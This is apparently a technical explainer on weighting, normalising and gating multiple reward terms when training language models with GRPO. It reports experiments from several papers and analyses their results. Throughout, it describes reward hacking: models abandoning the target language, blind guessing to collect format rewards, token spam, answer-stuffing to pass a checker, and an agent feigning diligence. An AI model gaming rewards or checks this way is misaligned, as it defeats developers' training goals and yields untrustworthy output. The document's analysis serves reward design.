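$$\text{Corr}(R_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k} \text{Cov}(R_k, R_j)}{\sigma\,\sigma_k}$$

If the reward terms are uncorrelated, each term's correlation with the advantage is its effective weight, $\sigma_k / \sigma$, where $\sigma_k$ is the term's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is that of the total reward. With two terms whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second term.

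One experiment trained models of about 3 billion parameters to translate into Japanese, using two rewards: BLEURT, which measured agreement with a reference translation, and jReadability, which measured how easy the Japanese text was to read. The jReadability scores varied more than the BLEURT scores. Llama-3.2-3B first learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. Given a sentence about technology and working from home, it produced a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. Across the test set, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

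The remedy in *MO-GRPO* is to normalise each term within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{i,k} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

With this change, the Llama model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 on BLEURT. GPT-4o-mini chose its translations over the original model's in 69% of comparisons, compared with 36% for the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

When the target language was Chinese, the readability score had the same loophole, so Ichihara and colleagues also tried to close it directly by adding a large penalty for output in any other language. The table gives results for Llama.

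| | Not in Chinese | Judge's preference | Not in Chinese, with penalty | Judge's preference, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7% | 50% | 14.7% | 50% |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 70.7% | 28.3% | 1.2% | 69.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Ordinary GRPO gained nearly all of the benefit once the readability score stopped rewarding the wrong language. Correcting the score was the better fix, but normalisation is useful when the developer hasn't noticed the flaw, because it makes the flawed score less influential. Dropping the standard deviation alone didn't help, as expected given that $\sigma$ cancels.

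Giving every term equal influence also has a drawback. Ichihara and colleagues give an example in which three outputs score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on one reward and 0.15, 0.13 and 0.05 on another. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of about −1.26, 0.07 and 1.19 (correcting an arithmetic slip in the paper). Normalising each term first gives −0.30, 0.46 and −0.16, so the third output falls from best to second and has a negative advantage. A difference of 0.08 on the second reward has outweighed one of 0.4 on the first. That is appropriate if the two rewards matter equally, but not if the first is accuracy and the second is a minor question of style.

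Equal influence can stop learning when the terms conflict. In a chat experiment, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long responses with a reward for matching the length of a reference. GRPO raised Qwen's reward-model score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO finished at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where it had started. The researchers consider this the desired result, but a developer might not want to pay for training that changes the scores so little.

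### Correct answers with negative advantages

A length penalty can also give a correct answer a negative advantage. In *DRPO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider six responses, three correct with an accuracy reward of 1 and three incorrect with a reward of 0. The correct ones have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, and a length penalty reduces their rewards to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The longest correct answer is now below the six-response mean of 0.255, so its advantage falls from 1 to −0.17 and GRPO makes it less likely.

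In general, a correct answer with reward $r_i$ gets a negative advantage when

$$r_i < \rho\,\bar{r}_C$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the group that is correct, $\bar{r}_C$ is the average reward of the correct answers, and wrong answers earn 0. The reversal in this example depends on a very strong penalty. The rewards match Arora and Zanette's formula with $\alpha = 1$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the three correct answers would earn 0.89, 0.84 and 0.68, and the longest would have an advantage of about +0.69. It would turn negative only if more than about 85% of the group were correct, and on questions that easy many developers would want to discourage the longest answer.

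Even when no sign changes, the length term weakens the accuracy signal. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, work this out for a reward of $1 - \gamma L_i$ for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. Before any division, the advantage of a correct answer is

$$A_i = (1 - \rho) - \gamma\,(L_i - \rho\,\bar{L}_C)$$

where $\bar{L}_C$ is the average length of the correct answers. Suppose half the group is correct, correct answers average 4,000 tokens and $\gamma$ is 0.0001. A correct answer of exactly average length should neither gain nor lose from the length term, but the formula compares its 4,000 tokens with a baseline of 2,000. Its advantage is 0.3 instead of 0.5, and each wrong answer's is −0.3 instead of −0.5. The gap between right and wrong has shrunk by 40%. Dividing by the standard deviation would restore part of it, because that has shrunk too.

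Both papers solve this by comparing the length of each correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers. Li, Chen and colleagues replace GRPO's objective with one that raises the likelihood of every correct answer, but more so for short ones. On GSM8K, their 1.5-billion-parameter model's output became 77% shorter and its performance fell by 1.1%, compared with 68% and 4.3% for the closest baseline. Peng and colleagues compute separate advantages for accuracy and length, then multiply the length advantage by the share of answers in the group that are correct, so length counts less on hard questions.

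In their tests on DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding a linear length penalty cut average length on four benchmarks from 6,061 tokens to 4,747, but lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 64.6%. Using separate advantages gave 68.5% accuracy at 4,908 tokens. The gap between the two methods was widest on GSM8K, where the linear penalty gave 76.1% accuracy at 421 tokens and separate advantages gave 85.0% at 1,211. The method with separate advantages also adjusts to difficulty and uses a slightly different estimator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline.

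### Normalising every term

In January 2026, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed the best-known version of per-term normalisation in *GDPO*. Their method normalises each term within its group, multiplies it by its weight, adds the results, and then normalises those sums across the whole batch. The last step stops the advantages from growing as a developer adds terms. Without it, some runs failed to converge.

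The motivating example for GDPO uses groups of two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. In one group, the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one, for totals of 0 and 1. In another group, the second rollout earns both, for totals of 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups. Before normalising across the batch, GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first group and ±1.41 in the second, so earning both rewards produces a stronger update than earning one.

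Liu and colleagues count how many distinct advantage values each method can produce and treat a higher count as a better training signal. This is a weak argument, because adding random noise could also raise the count. The count also hides a case that GDPO doesn't solve. Suppose three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. All the totals are 1, so GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. It does so for each reward separately, but with equal weights these advantages cancel when added.

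A more practical benefit of GDPO is that the designer's weights mean the same thing in every group. In the four-rollout example, suppose brevity scores 0 or 1 and has a weight of 0.03. When all the answers are correct, GDPO gives advantages of ±0.03 before the batch step, while accuracy in an evenly mixed group gives ±1. This works only if the weight multiplies the term after normalisation. If the designer leaves the scores of 0.02 and 0.05 in the reward function and gives the term a weight of 1, normalisation turns them into −1 and +1.

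The experiments on mathematics used a correctness reward of 0 or 1 and a length reward of 1 for any response of at most 4,000 tokens. This table gives accuracy on AIME 2024, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
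| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO on all three models while keeping more responses within the limit. But none of the models regained its original AIME score, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct still lost almost 7 points. For the two larger models, GRPO and GDPO scored within a point of each other on the other four benchmarks. GDPO's advantage on AIME was about two of the 30 problems for the smallest model and less than one for the others.

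*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) also compares GDPO and GRPO, on programming tasks with seven reward terms. Their average scores over four benchmarks differed by at most 0.2 points on models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 48.9% and GRPO 47.3%. Per-term normalisation therefore seems to help modestly in these settings, and it may help more when the terms have very different spreads.

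Normalising each term separately has its own risk when a term barely varies. If 15 of 16 rollouts pass a format check, the one that fails gets a format advantage of −3.87, even if it failed because of a stray space. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a lower bound on the noise in a prompt's update is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, all else being equal. Dividing each term separately exposes every term to this problem.

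### Why the easy term is satisfied first

DeepSeek-R1-1.5B learned the length reward first with both GRPO and GDPO, which normalise rewards differently. Within about 100 steps it earned nearly the maximum reward for length, while its correctness reward fell. It then regained more of the lost correctness with GDPO than with GRPO. With GRPO, correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps, and the longest responses in each batch grew sharply.

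When the length and accuracy terms have equal effective weights, meaning they contribute the same spread to the advantages, the length term will probably still improve first because it is easier to learn. A model can meet a length limit on almost any question by stopping earlier, so updates from thousands of prompts reinforce the same simple change. The changes that make an answer correct differ from one problem to the next.

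Liu and colleagues then tried to protect correctness by lowering the length weight for the 7-billion-parameter model. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tested length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the length limit by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. The share clearly increased only at 0.25.

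As in the break-even calculation for a blind guess, the weight matters most near the value at which another behaviour becomes better. If staying under 4,000 tokens is the best policy at a weight of 1, it may still be the best at 0.5, and the model then learns much the same behaviour. A developer who tests only 1, 0.9 and 0.8 could therefore wrongly conclude that the weight has no effect. Changing the weight had a more gradual effect once the researchers gave the length reward only for correct answers.

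### Three results from dropping the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation can inflate a trivial bonus, but removing the division failed badly in a tool-calling experiment by Liu and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call outside programs, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs.

| | Accuracy | Correct format |
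|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The paper attributes the missing format to unstable training, but the ranges of the two rewards suggest a more specific explanation. Correctness can vary by 6 points and format by only 1, so correctness usually dominates when both vary. When all the rollouts in a group are equally correct, ordinary GRPO can still give format a full-sized advantage because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, format's contribution stays small in those groups too. The model also started with the right format less than 5% of the time, and at that rate only about one in six groups of four rollouts would contain an example to reinforce.

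The inflation that ruined Wang's agents may therefore have been what taught this model its format.

| Experiment | With the standard deviation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a prediction reward | 0 to 1% success | Close to the baseline |
| Tool calling | 76.3% correct format | 0% correct format |
| Translation into Chinese | 68.7% in the wrong language | 70.7% in the wrong language |

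Removing the division by the group's standard deviation helps when a small term is harmful and dominates groups where the main reward is constant. It hurts when the small term is necessary and the model learns it mostly from those groups. It makes little difference when the harmful term already has the largest spread, as readability did in translation. Before removing the division, a developer should check which terms vary in groups where accuracy is constant.

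### Why normalisation failed on a search agent

Verma tried per-term normalisation on a 4-billion-parameter search agent and abandoned it after four versions. The agent's reward had five terms: correctness, whether the retrieved text supported the answer, and penalties for the number of searches, repeated searches and malformed actions. The first version normalised all five. Later versions used different terms or combined them differently. One crashed or became unstable, another ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning anything, and the last showed no learning by about step 250. None beat the earlier method of adding the terms before normalising.

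Verma also called this method GDPO, but its design is separate from NVIDIA's. Verma describes normalising the terms and combining them, but does not mention the batch-wise step that NVIDIA found important for stability. Two of the four runs also ended in technical failures, so the results are weak evidence against NVIDIA's version.

Verma's explanation is still plausible. The terms were correlated, because an agent that searches well finds better support for its answers but is also penalised for more searches. The theorem in *MO-GRPO* lets us estimate the effect. If five normalised terms have equal weights and are uncorrelated, correctness has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, with the advantage. Now suppose that correctness and support have a correlation of 0.5, as do the two search penalties, and that each of the first pair has a correlation of −0.5 with each of the second. If the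 term for malformed actions is uncorrelated with the rest, the correlation between correctness and the advantage falls to 0.29. The agent would then get conflicting signals about whether to search at all.

Normalisation would also weaken a safeguard in the reward. Before these experiments, Verma had multiplied the four auxiliary terms by a number that was near zero for wrong answers, in order to keep the terms small on hard questions. Normalising the terms after that multiplication would expand the small values back to full size, while normalising the original terms instead would leave the safeguard out. Either way, the auxiliary terms would regain their influence on hard questions.

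NVIDIA's tasks had two or three reward terms, including correctness, so treating them equally still left correctness with a large share. The search agent had five terms, including correctness. Giving every term the same spread is riskier when there are many auxiliary terms, because each new one reduces correctness's share.

### Methods that account for correlation

Two newer methods use the correlations directly. Hu and colleagues note that the variance in GRPO's denominator is the sum of every variance and covariance among the reward terms. In their three-term example, the third term accounts for 91% of this sum because of its large scale, although it is almost unrelated to the other two. Their method, *CorrGRPO*, replaces each covariance with a correlation, so scale no longer affects the denominator. In the four-rollout example, only the bonus varies, so the denominator is 1 and the advantages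 stay at ±0.015.

This changes how strongly each group affects the policy but not the balance of terms within a group. On the programming tasks, it beat GRPO by an average of 0.8 to 4.2 points across the four model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 51.5%, compared with 48.9% for GDPO.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Disagree*, argue that per-term normalisation with fixed weights only averages conflicting terms. Their method, GRAB, calculates new weights for every group from the correlations between terms. It gives less weight to terms that duplicate one another, gives more to terms that conflict with the rest, and ignores any term whose spread is below a threshold. On video questions, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote 13 to 39% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was competitive with that of carefully tuned fixed weights.

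With GRAB, developers don't have to search for weights, but its formula doesn't make accuracy more important than length. When there are two terms, it always gives each a weight of one half, then applies those weights to the original scores. Developers with a clear order of priorities may prefer to set the weights themselves.

### Whether fewer terms are better

*Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards*, Pradipta's bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, gives some evidence for using few reward terms. Pradipta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,000 GSM8K questions, five times with each of three rewards. The model scored 48.4% when the reward was weighted 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for format. Adding terms for length and repetition lowered the score to 22.8%, and three of the five runs collapsed. With a fifth term for phrases such as "Step 1", the model scored 29.9%.

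Pradipta concludes that simpler rewards work better, but the number of terms can't be the whole explanation, since five terms did better than four. The length term is a likelier cause. Its score for a wrong answer rose from −0.9 to −0.1 as the response approached 500 tokens. At a weight of 0.1, that rise added only 0.08 to the reward, compared with 0.8 for a correct answer. But in a group of six wrong answers with the right format, only length and repetition varied, and GRPO's normalisation would have scaled their small differences up to the same spread as in any other group. Pradipta did find that models trained with this reward produced long responses with little content.

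The thesis covers one small model and one set of easy problems, and the format weight also fell from 0.2 to 0.05 when the new terms were added. It is a useful warning about giving small length rewards to wrong answers, but weak evidence for a general rule about how many reward terms to use.

### Setting weights from the spread within groups

A developer can estimate effective weights before training, using only rollouts from the starting model:

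1. Sample a few hundred prompts, with as many rollouts per prompt as training will use. Save each term's score separately, before applying any weight.

2. Sort the groups by whether the answers are all wrong, mixed or all right. In each category, calculate the average standard deviation of each term within a group. Don't pool the rollouts from different prompts, because a term can vary greatly between prompts and hardly at all within them, and GRPO learns only from differences within a group.

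3. Decide how much influence each auxiliary term should have relative to accuracy in the mixed groups. If $t_k$ is that target ratio, and $s_a$ and $s_k$ are the average spreads of accuracy and the auxiliary term, the nominal weight is

$$w_k = t_k\,\frac{w_a s_a}{s_k}$$

Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1 and a spread of 0.4, and the developer wants format and length each to have a fifth as much influence as accuracy.

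| Term | Average spread in mixed groups | Target ratio | Nominal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Format (0 or 1) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Length penalty (thousands of tokens) | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The format weight is eight times the length weight, although both terms have the same influence.

4. Compare each weight with its break-even value against guessing, and use the smaller one. Spread indicates which term will steer the first updates. It says nothing about which behaviour earns the most in the end. The format weight of 0.4 in this table would be too high for the earlier example in which guessing paid off above about a third.

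5. Decide what should happen in groups where accuracy doesn't vary. Once an auxiliary term varies, a filter that discards groups with equal total rewards will keep groups of entirely wrong answers. Filtering on accuracy avoids this. Groups of entirely right answers are worth keeping, because they are a relatively safe place to learn brevity, but batch-wise division or subtracting only the mean will stop a tiny bonus from getting a full-sized advantage there.

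6. Try per-term normalisation if the spreads differ so much between prompts that no fixed weight suits them all. In TRL, a widely used training library, the setting is `normalize_then_sum`, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, and the weights are a separate list. Enter the target ratios there. Leave out a term in any group where it hardly varies, as GRAB does. Verma's rule is stricter: normalise an auxiliary term only if its variance overwhelms the main reward, and only after tying its payment to correctness.

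7. Test weights that differ by factors of two to four, and measure the spreads again every 50 to 100 steps. A length term can gain influence as the model improves, because more groups then contain only correct answers.

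## Paying auxiliary terms only for correct answers

In a weighted sum, a wrong answer can still earn every auxiliary reward, whatever the weights. Gating prevents this by granting those rewards only when the answer is correct. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) compares the two approaches on prompts where a response can earn the main reward or the auxiliary one, but never both. With GRPO, no positive weight is safe for some of these prompts, so none is safe for a training set that includes them. In the paper's experiments, changing the weights affected when the auxiliary reward took over, but not whether it did.

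### Three ways to build a gate

The simplest gate is a hard condition. If $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r_k$ is the score on auxiliary term $k$, the reward is

$$R = a\Big(1 + \sum_k w_k r_k\Big)$$

When an answer can be partly correct, the designer also has to choose how correct it must be to receive the auxiliary rewards. Liu and colleagues rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, but gave the length reward only to programs that passed every test. A short program that passed nine tests out of ten therefore received 0.9 and no length reward.

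The accuracy reward can also be made conditional on an auxiliary term. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) adds its accuracy and confidence rewards only if the format is correct, which has much the same effect as a strict answer extractor.

Multiplying the terms together is a stricter design. Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, trained models to answer questions about images with the reward

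$$R = 0.9\,(J \times T \times A) + 0.1\,F$$

$A$ is correctness and $F$ is format. $J$ is 1 if the model correctly decides whether the question needs extended reasoning. $T$ is the average of three yes-or-no verdicts from a judge model, on the logic, the facts and whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

Multiplying the terms makes the accuracy reward depend on the other terms as well. If the model reasons at length about an easy question and answers it correctly, $J$ is 0 and the response receives only 0.1, the same as a wrong answer in the right format. If the reward instead added the other terms only when the answer was correct, this response would keep its accuracy reward.

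The 8-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% on the MathVision benchmark when Shu and colleagues multiplied the three terms and 46.1% when they averaged them. Multiplying also scored 3.1 points higher than averaging on LogicVista and 2.3 points higher on MMMU. These results favour a product over an equal average, but Shu and colleagues did not test a one-way gate or an average that gave accuracy more weight.

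Verma uses a smooth gate for answers that can be partly right. The correctness score is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the words of the answer overlap with those of the reference. The reward is

$$R = F_1 + g(F_1) \times \text{auxiliary terms}, \qquad g(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The gate is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.17 when F1 is 0.3, 0.31 when it is 0.5 and 0.73 when it is 1.

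Verma's smooth gate is useful because it gives a nearly correct answer some auxiliary reward. Verma argues for it on other grounds, that it keeps the reward differentiable and the updates stable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward, so smoothness has no value in itself. With a right-or-wrong check, the gate takes only the values 0 and 0.73, which makes it a hard gate with a smaller weight.

A smooth gate also gives poor answers a little auxiliary reward. If every answer in a group has an F1 of 0.1, their rewards can differ only in the auxiliary terms, and GRPO's normalisation scales even small differences up to full-sized advantages. A hard gate with a threshold of 0.5 would give this group no auxiliary reward.

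The correctness score must also distinguish small differences reliably. When Shu and colleagues replaced yes-or-no verdicts with scores between 0 and 1, accuracy on LogicVista fell from 63.8% to 59.4%. They suggest that a judge model can't consistently tell a 0.7 from a 0.8. A smooth gate therefore suits a computed score, such as word overlap, better than a judge's rating.

### The guessing example with a gate

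In the earlier worked example, a blind guess beat honest reasoning by 2.05 to 1.8 when accuracy, format and length each had a weight of 1. Suppose a hard gate now controls format and length, and that the terms are independent, so correct answers pass those two tests as often as wrong ones do. The expected rewards become

$$\text{honest} = 0.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.4) = 1.15, \qquad \text{guess} = 0.05\,(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.15$$

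The guess still passes both auxiliary tests every time, but it collects for them only on the 5% of questions it gets right.

Even with gating, guessing can have a higher expected reward than honest reasoning on some questions. If honest accuracy is 0.06, the expected reward is $0.06(1 + 1.3w)$ for honest reasoning and $0.05(1 + 2w)$ for guessing, so guessing is better rewarded once $w$ exceeds about 0.45. The table gives the honest accuracy at which the two expected rewards are equal.

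| Auxiliary weight $w$ | Tie with a weighted sum | Tie with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 6.1% |
| 1 | 75% | 6.5% |

With the gate, the tie point never rises above 7.7%, no matter how large the weight is. A developer could either accept guessing on questions the model almost never solves or leave those questions out of training.

A quick attempt at the problem is more likely than a blind guess to earn more reward than careful reasoning. At a weight of 1, a correct answer earns 2.3 on average if it comes from careful reasoning, and 3 if it comes from a quick method that always passes both tests. A quick method that is right 39% of the time therefore earns more than a careful one that is right 50% of the time. At a weight of 0.2, the quick method would have to be right more than 45% of the time. Gating prevents the model from abandoning accuracy altogether, but the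 weight still determines how much accuracy the model can give up while increasing its total reward.

The independence assumption also overstates the reward for honest reasoning, because correct solutions to hard problems tend to be long. If only 10% of them met the length limit, the tie at a weight of 1 would rise from 6.5% to 7.5%. A designer should estimate these pass rates from correct responses alone.

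### Two tests of a gated length reward

Liu and colleagues compared two versions of the length reward on DeepSeek-R1-7B. They gave it either to any response of at most 4,000 tokens or only to correct responses within that limit. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had made little difference for this model. The table gives the results with ordinary GRPO and with GDPO.

| | Accuracy on AIME 2024 | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
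|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, correct only | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| GDPO, any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, correct only | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

The gate raised AIME accuracy with both algorithms, and with GDPO the model finished above its original score. It also kept the model from maximising the length reward at the start of training, so the correctness reward dipped only slightly before it recovered. With GRPO, however, losses on other benchmarks offset the AIME gains, and the average did not change. The 4.6-point gain with GDPO equals between one and two of the 30 AIME problems.

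More responses exceeded the length limit because wrong answers no longer earned reward for being short. Some of the extra accuracy may therefore come from longer reasoning rather than from the gate itself. The gated version alone would not suit a developer who needs a strict limit in deployment.

Han and colleagues found the opposite effect on length. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model with a relative length bonus that rewards brevity. When only correct answers could earn the bonus, the model reached 63.3% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and used 2,710 tokens on average. When all answers could earn it, accuracy was lower, at 60.2%, and responses were longer, averaging 4,658 tokens.

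The researchers attribute this to conflicting signals, since a short wrong answer and a long correct one can then earn similar rewards. The range of lengths in each group may also have contributed. If the bonus compares only two correct answers, of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, their lengths differ by the whole range. If the comparison also includes a wrong answer of 8,000 tokens, the correct answers differ by only a seventh of the range, which leaves little incentive to shorten the longer correct answer.

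Other runs in the same study make the result less convincing. The model averaged 3,974 tokens with no length bonus and 4,547 with a gated bonus and a larger accuracy weight. A length bonus shouldn't make responses longer, so the difference between single runs may be largely due to chance.

### How a weighted sum failed on a search agent

Verma's search agent had the same problem, with more ways to earn reward. Its original reward was a weighted sum of an F1 score, a grounding term that compared the answer's words with the retrieved passages, and penalties for searches and malformed actions.

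At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of test questions exactly right. By step 1,000 its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but test accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. At step 1,302 the responses became extremely long and training collapsed. Verma doubled the maximum length, in case truncation was the cause, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

According to Verma, the agent learned to look diligent by searching a lot and giving answers that seemed well supported. The logs only partly support this. At step 1,000 the grounding score was about 88%, but the agent was making only about one search per question. It was probably avoiding the search penalties and taking its answer from whatever the single search returned, which fails on questions that need two or three facts. Under either explanation, the flaw is that the agent could earn the auxiliary terms without being right.

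The replacement was the smooth gate, applied to all four auxiliary terms. Three of those terms are penalties, so the gate also exempts wrong answers from them. An agent whose answer shares no words with the reference can search fifty times without penalty, while an agent that answers correctly is penalized for each search. A perfect answer would even score below a useless one if the weighted penalties exceeded the grounding reward by more than about 1.37 ($1 - 0.73 \times 1.37 \approx 0$). Gated penalties therefore need a limit on their total, unlike gated bonuses.

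Verma then removed parts of the new design to see which ones mattered:

| Change to the gated reward | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 alone, with no auxiliary terms | Excessive searching, then collapse; stopped at about step 600 |
| Weighted sum without the gate | Survived, but performed worse and declined |
| Constant multiplier in place of the gate | Worst of the changes to the reward's structure |
| No grounding term | Ran out of memory at about step 618 |
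| No search-cost penalty | Paused at about step 250 |

The ungated run supports the claim that gating improves training, but not that training on a weighted sum inevitably collapses, because this run did not. One likely reason is that these later runs used Clip-Cov, a form of clipping meant to keep the policy's outputs varied. Without Clip-Cov, the gated agent also avoided collapse, but its performance fluctuated. A constant multiplier gives a weighted sum with different weights, so its poor result suggests that the weights, or chance, mattered too.

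Because the runs were not finished, it is unclear which term the original agent exploited. Chance is also a serious concern, since Verma estimates that confirming a 5-point difference between two designs would take 16 training runs of each. The gate is a sensible response to the failure, but this project alone is weak evidence of how much the gate helps.

### When no rollout is correct

A hard gate gives zero reward to every answer in a group with no correct ones, so every advantage in that group is zero. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no correct answer. This helps with a length term, which would otherwise teach the model to stop reasoning early in those groups. But if the model hasn't learned the required format, the gate can prevent training from starting.

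Partial credit can let more answers qualify for the auxiliary terms. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model with three rewards. One gave credit only for an exact match with the reference, another used the F1 score, and a third used F1 but gave 0.1 to a well-formatted answer with no overlap.

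The best run raised average exact-match accuracy on seven benchmarks from 9.2% to 35.2%. The exact-match reward did worst with all three random seeds, even though the benchmarks were also scored by exact match. At a success rate of 9%, a group of five rollouts contains no exact match 62% of the time, and an auxiliary term given only for exact matches would also contribute nothing in those groups.

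Grading correctness more finely can hurt performance, though. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of larger models in which a plain F1 reward did worse than exact match because the policy stopped giving answers. This didn't happen in their own F1 run, and they could not say what triggers it.

*VeriGate* (2026) uses the ordinary accuracy advantages when a group contains both right and wrong answers. When all the answers are wrong, it switches to scores from a process reward model, a network trained to judge individual steps of reasoning. This provides a signal on hard problems, but it relies on a learned judge when there is no correct answer available to check its scores.

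### Errors in the check and exploits among correct answers

Gating the auxiliary rewards on correctness makes an accurate correctness check more important, because each mistake in the check now affects those rewards too. A correct response that the check rejects loses them, and a wrong response that it accepts receives them all. Suppose a model learns that listing several answers in one box, in a short and correctly formatted response, passes the check 40% of the time. With the accuracy reward alone, this trick earns an average of 0.4, less than the 0.5 from honest reasoning. With gated format and length rewards, each weighted 1, it earns 1.2, more than the 1.15 from honest reasoning.

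Developers without reference answers sometimes treat the most common answer in a group of responses as correct. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) studies this kind of reward with a small auxiliary bonus for responses that agree with the majority. The bonus is too small to rank a dissenting response above one that agrees. But when every response agrees, normalisation again scales differences in the bonus up to full-sized advantages. If they all agree on a wrong answer, the model learns to write that answer more briefly or fluently.

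Gating doesn't guarantee that correct answers have a positive advantage either. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that auxiliary terms in general, not just length penalties, can reverse the advantage's sign.

Finally, a gate doesn't limit how a model raises an auxiliary score once a response meets the condition. For example, the direct likelihood bonus went only to responses that met at least one constraint, yet it still led Qwen3-1.7B to fill its responses with repetition.

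### Adding a penalty for each exploit

In *ATLAS*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined a gate with a penalty for one exploit. They gave a 7-billion-parameter vision model five new tokens, each standing for an operation such as drawing a line or marking a region. The model writes these tokens in its reasoning but doesn't draw anything. A response earns a bonus if it contains at least one of the tokens and reaches the right answer. The full reward also includes accuracy and format terms, a penalty for long responses and a penalty for using too many of the new tokens.

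Removing each term in turn lowered the average score on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception:

| Reward | BLINK average |
|---|---|
| All terms | 51.3 |
| No format reward | 50.0 |
| No length penalty | 49.2 |
| No penalty for token spam | 47.0 |

Without the spam penalty, the model wrote up to 18.7 of the special tokens per response, compared with about 4.8 normally. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning over the fine-tuned model's score of 46.0 also disappeared.

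The researchers say the model repeated special tokens to collect the token bonus, but by their own description one token is enough to earn it in full. Another possible cause is their training algorithm, which applies an extra update to the special tokens alone, using the advantage of the whole response. If a correct response contains five of them, training makes all five more likely, whether or not they helped. The penalty would counteract this repetition even though the bonus never rewarded it.

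A gate removes most of the reward for any shortcut that leads to wrong answers, including shortcuts the designer didn't foresee. A penalty works only against behaviour the designer has noticed, and each one adds a threshold and a weight to tune. A penalty can also create a new exploit. For example, the research-idea model began repeating sentences in response to the penalty on short explanations. But a gate could not have stopped the token spam in *ATLAS*, because the bonus already required a correct answer.

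### When to gate, cap, penalise or remove a term

A few hundred rollouts from the starting model are enough for a first decision. The developer sorts them into correct and wrong answers, then counts how many in each set satisfy the auxiliary term.

An auxiliary term should count only for correct answers if wrong answers satisfy it more easily than correct ones. If 80% of wrong answers but only 40% of correct ones meet a length limit, wrong answers earn a length reward twice as often when it is given regardless of correctness. The model should already solve enough of the training problems for the restricted term to count regularly. If it doesn't, fine-tuning on examples or adding easier problems should come first.

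An auxiliary term needs a cap if its score can keep rising after the response is good enough, even when only correct answers are rewarded for it. For example, a likelihood score and a count of tool calls both need either a maximum or a range that earns a fixed bonus.

Behaviour that is harmful whether or not the answer is correct should be penalised in both cases. For agents that use websites, Verma later recommended penalising unsafe actions, invalid tool calls and endless loops even when the task fails, and restricting only the efficiency terms to successful tasks. This reverses part of the search agent's design, which penalised malformed actions only when the answer was correct.

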